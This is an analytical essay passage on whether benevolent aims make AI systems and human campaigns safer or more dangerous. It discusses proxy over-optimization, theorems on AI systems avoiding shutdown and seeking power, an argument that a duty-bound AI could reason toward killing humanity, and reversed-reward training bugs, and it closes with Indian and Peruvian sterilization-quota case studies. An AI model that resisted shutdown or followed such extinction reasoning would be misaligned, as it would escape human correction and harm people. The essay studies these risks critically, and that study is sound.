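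A mistake this rare can stay hidden until very late. Suppose there are a billion safe settings that people and the system both score at 0.9, and one that causes a crash but that the system scores at 1.0. The system chooses each setting with probability proportional to e^(k × score), where k is the optimization pressure and score is the system's own. The chance of a crash is about 1 in 45,000 when k is 100, about one in three when k is 200, and 99% when k is 250. The vaccination programme declined slowly enough for an attentive manager to notice, but here a long record of safe operation would give almost no warning.

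In another of their models, the objective includes everything people care about and gets only the trade-offs wrong. A restaurant's AI system may have an objective that counts both meals served and customer satisfaction, yet still sacrifice satisfaction entirely to serve more meals. Including everything does provide some protection, because the agent will at least reach a point where no attribute could rise without another falling. That point is the worst possible one only in rather unnatural cases.

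Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic proxies exist, but they don't show that training is likely to produce one. They describe the proxy in their continuous example as "not particularly natural" and expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. To estimate the risk, we would need to know how often training produces each kind of proxy, which their model does not cover.

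### Different aims, similar means

Another argument for the same view is instrumental convergence, the idea that a few intermediate goals, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown, help with a very wide range of final goals. An AI system cannot cure cancer or spread it after someone has switched it off, and it could probably do either faster with more money and computing power. If agents pursue these intermediate goals, a benevolent system and a harmful one may behave alike for a long time, and either may hurt people who stand in its way.

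In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the idea a mathematical form. In a simplified example, an agent can let its operators switch it off, or it can carry on and choose among three other final states. In three-quarters of the possible ways to assign four different rewards to these four states, the highest reward falls on a state other than shutdown, so the best policy is to avoid shutdown. With 99 other states, the share is 99%. Turner and colleagues proved for a broad class of environments that the best policies for most reward functions, counted in this way, tend to keep options open.

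The count of possible rewards includes good and bad goals alike, but it does not predict which reward a system will have, because developers do not choose rewards at random. A reward for accepting shutdown may be a small part of the count, yet developers may deliberately train for it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* likewise treats the argument as conditional, since whether resources and continued operation become useful to a system depends on the system and its constraints.

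Philosophers have pressed further objections. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

- Power would help agents achieve many different goals.
- Many agents would therefore pursue power.
- They would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently if they succeeded.

Only the last claim supports the fear of catastrophe, and it does not follow from the first. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank, even if guaranteed to get away with it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. Thorstad argues that neither the theorems nor the usual informal arguments establish the last claim. The philosopher Adam Bales has also questioned whether AI systems will behave like maximizers of a goal.

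Thorstad tests the point on an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligent system has the goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it gives every living person several tumours, because testing millions of compounds on everyone is the fastest route to a cure. Thorstad described this plan to GPT-4o and asked whether it would do the same. Its answer was no, on the grounds that the purpose of a cure was to save lives and reduce suffering.

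That reply shows that the model can identify what is wrong with the plan, which Russell's imaginary system apparently cannot. But it is weak evidence about what an agent would do after long training that rewarded it only for faster cures. Thorstad's argument does not quite contradict the theorems, because an agent that weighs consent and suffering as well as the cure is not maximizing the cure alone. Thorstad objects that developers do not need to build a system with such a crude objective, and may be unlikely to.

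### When a small error stays small

Thorstad also points out that a system could be misaligned just because it slightly overvalues people drinking green tea. Nobody expects that to end in disaster, and a short proof shows why.

Let V be the true value of a policy and P its score on the proxy, measured on the same scale. Suppose P and V differ by at most ε for every policy the agent could choose. Let a be the policy with the highest proxy score and b the policy with the highest true value.

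1. V(a) ≥ P(a) − ε, because the proxy overrates a by at most ε.
2. P(a) ≥ P(b), because a has the highest score.
3. P(b) ≥ V(b) − ε, because the proxy underrates b by at most ε.

Together, these give V(a) ≥ V(b) − 2ε, so maximizing the proxy loses at most 2ε compared with the best possible policy. If true value runs from 0 to 100 and ε is 3, the loss is at most 6. It can reach 6 if the best policy is worth 80 but scores 77 on the proxy, while another policy is worth 74 and also scores 77.

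The proof sets no limit on the strength of the search, so an objective that meets the proof's condition with a small ε is safe at any pressure. An agent pursuing it would behave nothing like a malicious one. This is the best reply to the claim that the aim makes little difference.

The theorems do not contradict this reply, because their proxies do not meet its condition. In the railway example, the proxy is wrong by 1.0 about the crash, so the proof limits the loss only to 2.0, which rules out nothing on a scale from 0 to 1. When an objective omits an attribute, the error can be as large as that attribute's contribution to value. If Marklund and colleagues are right about how much information a safe objective needs, a proxy accurate enough everywhere to guarantee safety must contain at least that much.

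The dispute is therefore about where the error is small. Developers usually measure it on familiar cases, where the average can be tiny even if the error on one unfamiliar policy is enormous. If a proxy misjudges one of a billion railway settings by 1.0 and gets the rest right, its average error is about one billionth. A maximizer tends to select the policies that the proxy overrates, so the largest error matters more than the average.

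### What would settle it

Testing the plans that score highest on the proxy could help settle this, while better accuracy on more familiar cases would not be enough. The proof uses only how much the proxy overrates the policy the agent selects and how much it underrates the best one, so researchers do not have to check every policy. They can use a strong search to find the highest-scoring plans, measure the true value of those plans independently, such as through a long trial or careful expert review, and then repeat the test with stronger and stronger searches. Overrating that levels off at a small amount would support the people who trust good aims, while overrating that keeps growing would support their critics. A level stretch would not be conclusive, because the next increase in pressure might lead to a spike like the one in the railway example.

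Neth notes that Leo Gao and colleagues found the familiar rise and fall in true value when they optimized against a simplified reward model. A second, larger model stood in for human judgement in that experiment, so the "true" value was itself a proxy. Measuring true value directly is the main obstacle to gathering this kind of evidence, partly because some damage appears only after a delay.

Researchers could also study how often training produces a dangerous proxy, a question Cross and colleagues leave open. They could train many reward models on different samples of the same human judgements, optimize hard against each one, and count the collapses. A low rate would suggest that catastrophic proxies are mostly a theoretical possibility that rarely arises in training, at least at the pressures tested.

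In a small enough domain, people can check every option instead of relying on a sample. An engineer can check all four settings of the railway junction, and a computer could check a billion settings of a larger one if it had a reliable rule for recognizing a crash. Nobody can list every option open to an AI system that can write software, spend money and persuade people, and most of the worry about full pressure is about such systems.

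## The case that a good aim can be the more dangerous one

People who believe a helper could do more damage than a saboteur give three separate reasons. Outsiders may watch a benevolent project less closely, its supporters may feel entitled to use any means, and an agent that cares about minds may hurt them in ways that an indifferent agent has no reason to.

### Lowering people's guard

In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), the US Supreme Court upheld the convictions in a case where federal agents enforcing Prohibition, the national ban on alcohol, had tapped eight telephones over nearly five months in Washington state, where wiretapping was a crime. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, and thought it irrelevant that the agents were trying to enforce the law. He wrote that people need to be most watchful "when the government's purposes are beneficent", because those born to freedom already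 resist rulers who mean them harm. He saw a greater danger in "men of zeal, well-meaning but without understanding".

Brandeis supported this only by appealing to experience, and the case itself is a poor example. The majority ruled as it did mainly because the agents had not entered a house or seized anything, not because it trusted their purpose.

C. S. Lewis, in *The Humanitarian Theory of Punishment*, gives a fuller account of how a kind purpose could weaken resistance. Lewis, a novelist and Christian writer, opposed the view that the state should punish people only to cure them or to deter others. Under the older view, a thief serves a fixed sentence that matches the crime. If the purpose is to cure him, he stays until he is cured, and only the experts in charge can say when that is. Anyone can object that ten years is too long for theft, but few people can dispute a psychotherapist's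 finding that a patient is still ill. Lewis would rather live under robber barons than "omnipotent moral busybodies", because a baron's greed may eventually be satisfied, while people who torment others for the victims' own good keep going with the approval of their conscience.

But a good purpose doesn't have to replace limits on punishment, as it does in the case Lewis describes. Someone can believe that punishment should only reform or deter and still insist that the state never punish the innocent or hold anyone beyond a fixed term.

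The philosopher Karl Popper thought that one kind of benevolent aim nearly always leads people to suppress opposition. In *Utopia and Violence*, he considers planners who first settle on an ideal society and then judge every action by whether it brings that society closer. Science cannot show which ideal is right, so planners with different ideals are like rival religions. The work will also take a long time, and much of it will be wasted if people change their minds. The planners therefore have a reason to crush their rivals, then to suppress criticism, and finally to stamp out even the memory of other ideals. If Popper is right, benevolent planners of this kind destroy the willingness to accept correction that is supposed to make good aims safer.

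Popper recommended fighting definite evils, such as disease and illiteracy, by direct means, partly because people agree much more easily about what is intolerable than about what is perfect. He did not object to ideals or ambitious reform. His advice is sensible but not a complete safeguard, since officials could also describe India's sterilization campaign of the 1970s as a direct attack on poverty.

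In *The Pursuit of the Ideal* (1988), the historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin reached a similar conclusion from a different starting point. He held that genuine values, such as liberty and equality, conflict, so no society can have all of them in full. People who believe in a final harmony will think almost any sacrifice worth making for it, and will make real sacrifices for a harmony that never arrives.

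Many historical cases seem to support these writers, but they are hard to interpret because people with harmful aims also recruit supporters by claiming to do good. Lewis pointed out that a government wanting to get rid of Christians could classify religion as a neurosis and "cure" them, and nobody would call it persecution.

A simple count of atrocities can be misleading. Suppose 100 movements come to power, of which 97 profess good aims and 3 are openly harmful. If 20 of the 97 and 2 of the 3 commit atrocities, then 20 of the 22 movements that commit them profess good aims. Yet an openly harmful movement is more than three times as likely to commit atrocities, at 67% against 21%. The count also doesn't show how many of the 97 were sincere. So the historical record can't easily show that sincere good aims are more dangerous. It does give people a reason to take Brandeis's advice, because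 a stated good purpose is weak evidence of a real one.

### Does doing good license doing wrong?

Brandeis worried about how the public reacts to good purposes. Psychologists have studied a related effect on the people doing good. In moral licensing, someone who has just done something good behaves worse than they otherwise would.

Benoît Monin and Dale Miller reported an example in 2001. Participants chose one of five applicants for a job. For some participants the outstanding applicant was a white woman or a Black man, so choosing that person gave them some evidence that they were not prejudiced. For the others it was a white man. When participants then considered a different job, those in the first group expressed a stronger preference for men or for white people than the others did.

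In *Licensing via Credentials*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) repeated this experiment online with 932 Americans and did not find a consistent effect. When the second job raised the issue of race, the groups differed by only 0.02 to 0.08 standard deviations. When it raised the issue of gender, they differed by 0.38 to 0.50 standard deviations in the opposite direction, with the first group showing less preference for men. Xiao and colleagues also describe other failed replications, including one in which people who had bought green products were no more likely to cheat afterwards.

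*Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for the conflicting results. The researchers combined 115 experiments covering 21,770 participants. The average effect was 0.65 standard deviations when other people could see what participants did, but only 0.13 when nobody could. After correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results, they estimated 0.51 with observers and −0.01 without them. The corrected analysis favored a real effect by about nine to one with observers, and no effect by about the same odds without them. If this explanation is right, online experiments such as the one by Xiao and colleagues would be likely to find no effect.

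Rotella and colleagues suggest that once people have a good reputation, they can behave slightly worse without losing much respect. This would fit Brandeis's claim fairly well, because the explanation depends on onlookers becoming more lenient. But observed and unobserved experiments may differ in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that observation caused the difference. The misdeeds were also small. Rotella and colleagues do not expect anyone to steal a car after giving to charity, and running a coercive programme is much further still from the behaviour in these experiments.

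Researchers could test more directly whether good purposes make people less vigilant by giving auditors identical accounts, telling half of them that the accounts belong to a charity and the other half that they belong to a company, and counting the irregularities each group reports. In an experiment by Efendic and colleagues, people judged technologies less risky after reading about their benefits, which is closer to this test than most of the research on licensing.

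### An end that justifies any means

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to use evidence and careful reasoning to do as much good as possible. In *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*, Holden Karnofsky (2022) warned that doing as much good as possible, the movement's central idea, is dangerous if people take it too far. His warning carries some weight because he was one of the movement's main funders.

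Maximizing something means putting everything else aside for it, which is a terrible idea for anyone unsure they have chosen the right thing. Effective altruists cannot define or measure "the good", and they disagree about it. Some think that the more people in the distant future, the better, while others believe nearly the opposite. If both groups maximized without restraint, they would be enemies, even though both would be trying to do good.

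Honesty is another problem. A fundraiser who cares only about doing the most good has to ask whether to lie when a lie would bring in more donations. Karnofsky imagines that 80% of such people decide to be honest and 20% don't. The community would then be unusually dishonest, and honesty might stop working as well for the honest majority too.

One objection is that these people would be maximizing badly, since lies and broken promises tend to backfire and a competent maximizer would avoid them. Karnofsky agrees that such behavior would probably be bad for most versions of the good, but doubts that anyone can prove this convincingly enough to restrain everybody. Spreading a worthwhile goal can therefore still cause harm, because of what people do in its name.

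The best reason to think that a moral objective could be worse than an ordinary proxy, such as a vaccination target, is that it can stop people's conscience from holding them back. Staff may lie about the numbers to reach a vaccination target, but they usually know that the lie is wrong. Someone who lies in order to do the most good can believe that the lie is right.

Karnofsky thinks effective altruists mostly avoid these dangers because of their moderation and mixed values rather than the movement's ideas. One commenter on the essay went further and argued that most of the pressure on members is toward moderation, because they want other people to like them, grew up with ordinary moral beliefs, and want normal family lives. An AI system lacks these pressures, so its developers would have to train moderation into it.

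Two months after Karnofsky's essay, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the movement's largest donors and had promised to give most of his fortune away. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2023. In messages that Vox published soon after the collapse, he agreed that a lot of his talk about ethics had been a front. If that was true, FTX is better evidence that people can use a good cause as cover than that a good end can seem to justify any means.

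### Duties that lead to extinction

Developers could try to avoid the dangers of maximizing by giving an AI system duties instead, but D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues that this may not be much safer. Deontology is the family of moral theories that judge actions mainly by duties and permissions rather than by how good their consequences are. For example, most versions forbid a surgeon to kill one patient and use the organs to save three others.

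Many deontologists hold that the reasons against harming someone are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting someone. D'Alessandro shows how this principle could lead to the conclusion that nobody should have children:

1. A new person will experience both pain and pleasure.
2. Causing the pain is a harm, and causing the pleasure is a benefit.
3. A harmful act is wrong unless its benefits are dramatically greater than its harms.
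4. The benefits of a typical life are not dramatically greater than its harms.
5. Creating a new person is therefore wrong.

The result depends heavily on what "dramatically" means. Suppose a typical life contains five units of pleasure for every unit of pain. Creating that life is wrong if benefits must be ten times as large as harms, but permissible if they need only be twice as large. D'Alessandro considers the weaker requirement but points out that as harms and benefits approach equal weight, the theory starts to resemble the pursuit of good outcomes it was meant to replace.

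An AI system that accepted the argument might just refuse to help people have children. But it might also expect people to use it, or a modified version of it, to settle other galaxies and help create 10²³ people or more. Some philosophers believe that an agent should violate a few rights now if that is the only way to stop itself from violating many more later. On this view, the system should kill or disable the roughly 10¹⁰ people alive today, because that would prevent about ten trillion future violations for each person killed or disabled. A stricter version of this view would forbid the system to do anything wrong along the way, but might still let it persuade a few powerful leaders that humanity should die out.

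The rule "Do not kill" limits how an agent pursues its aims, but "Minimize the number of killings you will ever commit" is itself an objective, and a capable agent can pursue it without limits. Forethought worried that training could turn a rule into a goal in much this way.

Developers could absolutely ban dangerous actions, but almost any action has a tiny chance of causing serious harm, so a ban on all risk would stop the system from doing anything. They could instead ban actions with more than, say, a 1% chance of serious harm. But if every option exceeded 1%, the ban would not help the system choose between one that might kill a thousand people and one that might kill everyone. D'Alessandro concludes that nobody yet has an uncontroversial way to make any given moral theory safe by adding bans.

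The main weakness of the extinction scenario is its assumption that a system would follow one moral theory to a monstrous conclusion without doubting the theory. Most people who found that their moral principles favored extinction would decide the principles were wrong. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o about a plan to cure cancer by giving everyone tumors, the model also rejected it, so language models may learn some of this common sense. D'Alessandro agrees that people would have such doubts, but thinks we can't rely on an AI system to have them.

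D'Alessandro concludes that safety should come first when the possible harm is catastrophic, though he does not claim that moral training is pointless or that every moral AI would be dangerous. One reason is that people can usually reverse a safety measure but cannot reverse extinction. Another is that before trusting a system on moral grounds, people would have to be confident that the rules are correct, that training instilled them reliably, that the system applies them correctly, and that it approximates them well when it cannot apply them directly. If they were 90% sure of each, and the four were independent, they could be only about 66% sure of them all.

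A system that aimed at extinction for its own sake would still be worse, since it would need no long chain of reasoning to arrive at that aim. But a system whose goals did not involve suffering would not have this reason to end humanity.

### Near misses

Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, similarly argues in *Astronomical Suffering from Slightly Misaligned Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that an AI system with almost the right values could cause more suffering than one whose values have nothing to do with ours. Researchers use the term s-risks for risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, which may be worse than extinction if they occur.

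A system built only to make paperclips might kill everyone for raw materials, but it would have no reason to create minds for their own sake. A system built to benefit minds might create trillions of them, and all of them could suffer if its developers had made one mistake about what makes a life good. For example, it might keep people alive for as long as possible, whether or not they wanted to go on living.

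Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI risk, argued on Arbital that developers should stay well away from any design that could produce a fate worse than death after a small change. A system that contains an accurate description of everything people value could seek the opposite if one plus or minus sign in its code were wrong.

Something like this has happened on a small and harmless scale. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes how OpenAI researchers trained a language model to write text that people would rate highly. A coding error reversed both the reward and a penalty that was supposed to keep the text natural. If only the reward had been reversed, the model would probably have written gibberish. Instead it wrote fluent text that people would rate poorly. The researchers had asked people to give very low ratings to sexually explicit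 text, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The team was asleep at the time and discovered the problem when training had finished.

This is consistent with the proof that an agent loses little by maximizing a proxy that is nearly right about every policy. Near misses are dangerous when a small mistake in the design causes a large error in the value the system assigns to its options, as a wrong sign in the code does.

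The near-miss argument has good replies. Most small mistakes would not turn concern for minds into cruelty, and a system that slightly overvalued green tea would still give people good lives. Developers would also probably notice a reversed objective before releasing the system, as the OpenAI team did after training, although they could miss an error that appeared only in rare conditions. An indifferent system might also cause a great deal of suffering, for instance by creating minds to work or to experiment on to help it make paperclips.

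Even if we ignore that last possibility, the conclusion depends on probabilities and moral weights that nobody knows. Suppose an empty universe is worth 0, successfully giving an AI system human values is worth 100, and a near miss is worth −100. With a 10% chance of a near miss, the attempt is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80, compared with 0 for an indifferent system that kills everyone. Someone who gives suffering ten times as much weight would get 90 − 100 = −10 and prefer the indifferent system. If the chance of a near miss fell to 1%, the same person would get 99 − 10 = 89 and favor the attempt.

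Tomasik also compares a near miss with indifference, not with malice. A system that set out to cause suffering would not need a mistake to produce it.

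## Does a good purpose restrain the means? Sterilization quotas in India and Peru

Most of the evidence so far that a good cause can lead people to excuse harmful methods has come from arguments and small experiments. India in the 1970s and Peru in the 1990s provide evidence on a far larger scale. Both governments set out to reduce poverty by lowering birth rates. They gave officials sterilization quotas, and in both countries officials ended up forcing people to have surgery.

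### India, from payments to penalties

India launched the world's first state programme to limit population growth in 1951. By the end of that decade its policy makers agreed that fewer births would make the country richer. The programme began with advice in clinics and moved on to public education and free condoms (Pelras and Renk, 2022, *When Sterilizations Lower Immunizations*). Uptake stayed low. From 1966–67 the central government gave each state a yearly target for each type of contraception. The states were to meet these targets by paying people who agreed to a sterilization or an intrauterine device.

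The government wanted to reduce poverty, but it now used the birth rate as a stand-in for poverty and the number of sterilizations as a stand-in for the birth rate. Some officials already wanted to make sterilization compulsory, but the government preferred to persuade and pay people, partly because Indian politicians associated compulsion with communism during the Cold War.

In June 1975, when a court had just found her guilty of electoral malpractice, Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared a state of emergency that lasted 21 months. Her government censored the press and jailed about 140,000 people without trial. Her son Sanjay, who held no official post, took over the family planning drive. In April 1976 the central government announced that states could pass laws making sterilization compulsory.

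The targets barely changed, and Pelras and Renk could predict each state's 1976–77 target fairly well from the pattern of the two previous years. But the consequences of missing a target did change. *Coercive Policies and the Persistence of Violence* (Singh and Vincent, 2026) describes how states withheld pay and promotions from employees, including schoolteachers, until they had been sterilized or had met their quota. District officers who reached their targets won gold medals. Officials demanded sterilization certificates from people who wanted housing, irrigation, ration cards or public health care, and in some places the police used weapons and tear gas.

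Doctors in India sterilized 8.3 million people in 1976–77, including 1.7 million in September 1976 alone. Of the 8.3 million operations, 6.2 million were vasectomies, up from about 1.5 million the year before.

India's quotas set a minimum number of sterilizations but no maximum, and officials kept going after they had met them. The 17 largest states performed, on average, more than twice as many sterilizations as the central government had asked for, and Haryana, near Delhi, performed more than four times as many. Several states had raised the quota before passing it on to their staff, and Sanjay Gandhi toured the districts pressing for more.

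The number of sterilizations was also a poor measure of progress towards a lower birth rate. A vasectomy on a 60-year-old widower does almost nothing to the birth rate, but it counted as much towards the quota as one on a young father of four. The official rules excluded unmarried people, people over 55 and people with fewer than two children. After the Emergency, a government inquiry called the Shah Commission received 110,701 reports of sterilizations that broke these rules, along with 1,690 reports of deaths.

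### What the campaign did to births, crime and vaccination

Singh and Vincent found no evidence that the campaign reduced fertility. They used a 1986–87 survey of about 54,000 households to compare districts where the share of sterilized couples had grown quickly with districts where it had grown slowly. The campaign mainly targeted couples who already had two or more children, and these couples went on to have slightly more children in the districts where sterilization had risen faster, perhaps 0.1 more on average.

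That result is not very firm. When Singh and Vincent measured exposure by how widespread sterilization had become, instead of how fast it had grown, the pattern reversed, and couples who already had children had relatively fewer births afterwards. The operations may well have prevented births in the families they reached while other families had more. Pelras and Renk compared whole states and found that birth rates fell everywhere, but no faster where doctors had performed more sterilizations. Couples also used less contraception of every kind for some years after the Emergency, and one former health minister said that family planning had become "a dirty word". The eight million operations therefore seem to have reduced births only slightly, at best.

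Singh and Vincent studied crime in 199 districts from 1972 to 2013 by comparing changes in high-coercion districts with changes in the rest, a method called difference-in-differences. They counted a district as high-coercion if its share of sterilized couples had grown by more than the median, which meant to at least 4.4 times the previous year's share in 1976–77. If murders rose from 30 to 48 per million people in the high-coercion districts and from 30 to 40 in the others, for example, they would attribute the extra 8 to whatever set the high-coercion districts apart, provided the two groups' rates would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

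After the campaign, the annual murder rate rose by 8 per million people more in high-coercion districts than elsewhere, a difference equal to 17% of the average rate. Reported rapes rose by about 7 per million more, or 33%. The gap in murders lasted until 2006.

The murder figure is more reliable than the rape figure. Police rarely miss a murder, and theft and fraud showed no similar rise, so better record-keeping is an unlikely explanation. The increase in rapes appeared mainly in states with more police, which suggests that some of it reflects reporting, and it became smaller and less certain when larger districts were given more weight. Both results rely on only four years of crime data from before the campaign, a short period for checking whether crime was following the same trend in both groups of districts. The high-coercion districts also already had lower literacy, although the murder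 result held up when Singh and Vincent allowed for this.

It is not clear why a sterilization campaign would raise the murder rate decades later. The sterilized men were about 35 on average, so most of them had by then passed the ages at which murder arrests are common, and many of the later offenders had been too young to be sterilized. Singh and Vincent suggest that humiliation and threatened masculinity changed how men behaved and what they taught their sons. They found lower life satisfaction among older men in these districts and greater acceptance of wife-beating in some circumstances, but they present these findings as descriptive rather than as proof of their explanation.

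Pelras and Renk asked whether parents stopped trusting the health service. They measured coercion by how far each state had overshot its target:

coercion = (sterilizations performed − target) / target

A state with a target of 100,000 sterilizations that performed 200,000 would score 1, meaning that half of its sterilizations were above the target. The study then used a 1982 survey of rural families to compare children born after April 1976 with their older siblings and with older children in the same village. Comparing siblings removes the effect of anything about a mother that stays the same, such as her general attitude to medicine.

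The younger children in a state that scored 1 were 17% less likely to have had any vaccine than those in a state that exactly met its target, and 34% less likely to have had the triple vaccine, which protects against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus. In percentage points, the drop was smaller for the triple vaccine (about 7, against 14 for any vaccine) because only a fifth of the children had received it at all. With only 16 states to compare, the sibling comparison could not rule out chance for the triple vaccine, though it could for vaccines in general.

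Pelras and Renk did not measure trust directly, but they ruled out some other explanations. Clinics and staff did not decline more in the coercive states. Mothers there breastfed for as long as before, so they had not started to care less about their children. Gandhi's party also lost most heavily in those states at the 1977 election.

In the example of the health department with 100 hours of staff time, vaccination was the target, and other care suffered because it needed the same hours. In India the target was sterilization, and vaccination was among the things left out. The resource they shared was parents' willingness to let a government nurse near their children. The sterilization quotas damaged vaccination by reducing that willingness, which did not require diverting any money or staff.

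### Peru, twenty years later

Peru's campaign began with a real need. In the early 1990s, women with no schooling had an average of 7.1 children, compared with 1.9 for women with a college education, and poor women had little access to modern contraception. After winning re-election in 1995, President Alberto Fujimori made family planning central to his strategy against poverty. *Policy-Making, Trust and the Demand for Public Services* (Leon-Ciliotta, Zejcirovic and Fernández Bazán, 2022) describes the legal changes that followed. Public clinics began to offer free pills, condoms, intrauterine devices and sterilization, which many women must have welcomed. But health workers also lost the right to refuse a procedure. The government set monthly sterilization targets (12,000 women in 1997), and the health minister had to report progress to the president every month.

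The Inter-American Court of Human Rights' judgment on the campaign includes documents that set quotas for individual health workers. A notice to health staff in the Huancavelica region told each of them to recruit two or three patients a month for sterilization, and promised a prize to the clinic with the "lowest cost and greatest benefit". An October 1997 memo in the Piura region ordered a worker to recruit two patients that month and warned that the ministry would otherwise move to end the worker's contract. In March 1998, the ministry assured Peru's Ombudsman that its targets were only planning estimates and did not involve quotas for individual staff or penalties for missing them.

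In June 1997, Celia Ramos, a 34-year-old woman from Piura with three daughters, went to her local health post for dental treatment. Nurses then repeatedly visited her at home to persuade her to have her tubes tied. She signed a form on 1 July and had the operation two days later, in a health post without the drugs or equipment to handle an emergency. She had a severe allergic reaction and died after 19 days in hospital.

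In *Caso Ramos Durand y otros vs. Perú* (2026), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held Peru responsible for Ramos Durand's forced sterilization and death. The judgment, dated 25 November 2025, became public in March 2026. Newsday (2026) reported that it was the court's first ruling on forced sterilization in Peru. The court found that the highest levels of the state had organized a policy of mass sterilization, and that officials with incentives to recruit women had used coercion and threats. Her signature did not count as consent. According to *Ramos Durand et al. v. Peru* (2026) by the Global Justice Center, which had filed a brief in the case, the consent form left out the risks, the alternatives, the operation's permanence and her right to change her mind.

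Nobody knows how many of the operations were forced. The court cites a congressional investigation that counted about 314,600 women and 24,600 men sterilized. The Center for Reproductive Rights, in *Seeking Justice for Women Forcibly Sterilized in Peru*, gives a lower figure of more than 272,000 tubal ligations and says records of consent were missing or incomplete for 59% of them. Those records can't show how many women were forced, because a woman may have agreed without a complete form or, as the Ramos case shows, signed one without agreeing.

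Most Peruvians heard little about the abuses until Fujimori's government fell, because it controlled much of the press. Leon-Ciliotta and colleagues used this delay to study what happened when the news came out in 2001 and 2002. From an official registry of 6,794 women who said they had been sterilized against their will, they identified districts with many and few registered cases. They then compared these districts before and after the disclosure, using health surveys from 1991 to 2017.

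In districts with 10% more registered cases, contraceptive use fell by 0.7% after the disclosure, and use of care during pregnancy and birth fell by 4.1%. A combined measure of children's health worsened by 4.5%. The effects were still visible in 2017, at least 17 years after Fujimori's government fell. Women too young to have been targets of the campaign reacted as strongly as older ones.

The whole effect came from districts that had strongly supported Fujimori. Leon-Ciliotta and colleagues conclude that people who had trusted the government felt betrayed when they learned what it had done. If they are right, a government that people believe to be well-meaning has more trust to lose, and a campaign by a government that everyone already feared might have done less of this damage.

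Some families did benefit. Leon-Ciliotta and colleagues mention one earlier study in which the children of sterilized women were healthier and got further in school, and another that found lower infant mortality where the campaign had started early, though only among children of non-indigenous mothers. Peru's programme partly succeeded on its own terms, and a fuller account would have to weigh these gains against the deaths, the forced operations and the long decline in the use of health care. But free contraception without quotas might have produced many of the same gains.

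### Was it the quota or the dictatorship?

Authoritarian rule, rather than quotas, might explain the abuses in both countries. India offers a partial test, because it had sterilization targets for about thirty years, until it dropped them in 1996, and the Emergency covered less than two of those years.

| Period | Pressure behind the target | Checks on the government | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
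| India, 1966–75 | Payments to people who agreed | Elections, opposition, uncensored press | Numbers rose and fell with the payments |
| India, 1976–77 | Pay, jobs, housing and rations at stake | Press censored, opponents in jail | 8.3 million sterilizations in a year |
| India, 1977–96 | Payments again | Elections, opposition, uncensored press | Use of contraception dipped; no comparable campaign |
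| Peru, 1996–2000 | Contracts and prizes for staff, threats to women | Elections, but a tightly controlled press and courts | Roughly 270,000 to 340,000 sterilizations |

The objection is right that a target alone does not lead to mass coercion, since India also had targets in other decades without it. But people were still harmed in those decades. More men agreed to vasectomies when harvests were poor, so some of them were probably desperate for the money.

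Dictatorship doesn't explain everything either, because results varied widely among states under the same Emergency. Kerala fell slightly short of its sterilization target and Jammu and Kashmir missed its own by 41%, while Haryana far exceeded its target. The Shah Commission received more than four times as many complaints about family planning per head from the eight states that overshot the most as from the eight that overshot the least. Something below the national level made a large difference. How hard each state pressed its staff is a plausible explanation, but so is closeness to Delhi and to Sanjay Gandhi, since the worst states were the closest to both.

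Peru offers a small piece of evidence that better consent rules apparently do little while the pressure for numbers remains. In January 1998 the Ombudsman asked the health ministry to replace its recruitment targets. One of the programme's goals was that every woman who gave birth in a clinic should leave with a method of contraception, and the Ombudsman wanted this changed to leaving informed about all the methods. By March the ministry had accepted most of the recommendations, including a 72-hour wait before surgery and at least two counselling sessions, but had not yet changed the targets for contraceptive coverage. In 1999 the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights heard that mass sterilizations, often forced, were continuing. But Fujimori also remained in power, so the pressure for numbers may not be what kept them going.

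Most likely, the two causes worked together. The quota gave a nurse or a tax collector a reason to coerce people, and the dictatorship silenced anyone who could have stopped the coercion. An episode from 2020 fits this account. Officials in democratic India issued an order with the same kind of penalty, which allowed them to suspend health workers' pay for missing a sterilization target. Newspapers compared the order to the Emergency, and public criticism led the officials to withdraw it before it could have much effect.

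The official purpose did very little to restrain the methods. India's stated reason for family planning was the same in 1974 as in 1976, and the formula for the targets was roughly the same, but the methods were completely different. Before 1976, elections, newspapers, courts and a dislike of looking communist had held officials back. Once the government had removed most of these restraints, the wish to relieve poverty did not take their place. This is evidence against people who expect a good aim to limit the means. But it also supports their point about correction, because the campaign ended after the government called an election, which it then lost.

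The campaign's benevolent purpose may even have helped it. The World Bank provided 66 million dollars in support between 1972 and 1980, and foreign aid covered about a tenth of India's family planning budget during the Emergency. Indira Gandhi later received a United Nations award for her work on population. It is hard to imagine foreign donors treating an openly hostile programme this way, which is consistent with Brandeis's warning about beneficent purposes.

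### Was the aim ever benevolent?

A more radical objection is that we can learn nothing about good aims from these campaigns because their aims were bad. On this view, the governments wanted fewer poor people, or fewer members of particular minorities, and used poverty relief as the excuse.

The Inter-American Court found that Peru's policy focused on rural and indigenous women with little education, and that it rested on the idea of using social and economic criteria to limit who could choose to have children. Pelras and Renk cite historians who summarize the thinking behind the Indian campaign as stopping the poor "from spawning poverty by sterilizing them". They also mention intelligence reports that officials had singled out Muslims and tribal communities.

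Other evidence suggests that neither campaign was designed to target minorities. In India, Singh and Vincent found that a district's religious make-up did not predict how coercive its campaign was. Low literacy did, and so, to a lesser extent, did a large population from the lowest castes. Comparing districts would not, however, reveal whether officials singled out Muslims within a district. In Peru, Leon-Ciliotta and colleagues found no explicit targeting by ethnicity. The programme targeted places with high birth rates, which were mostly poor and rural.

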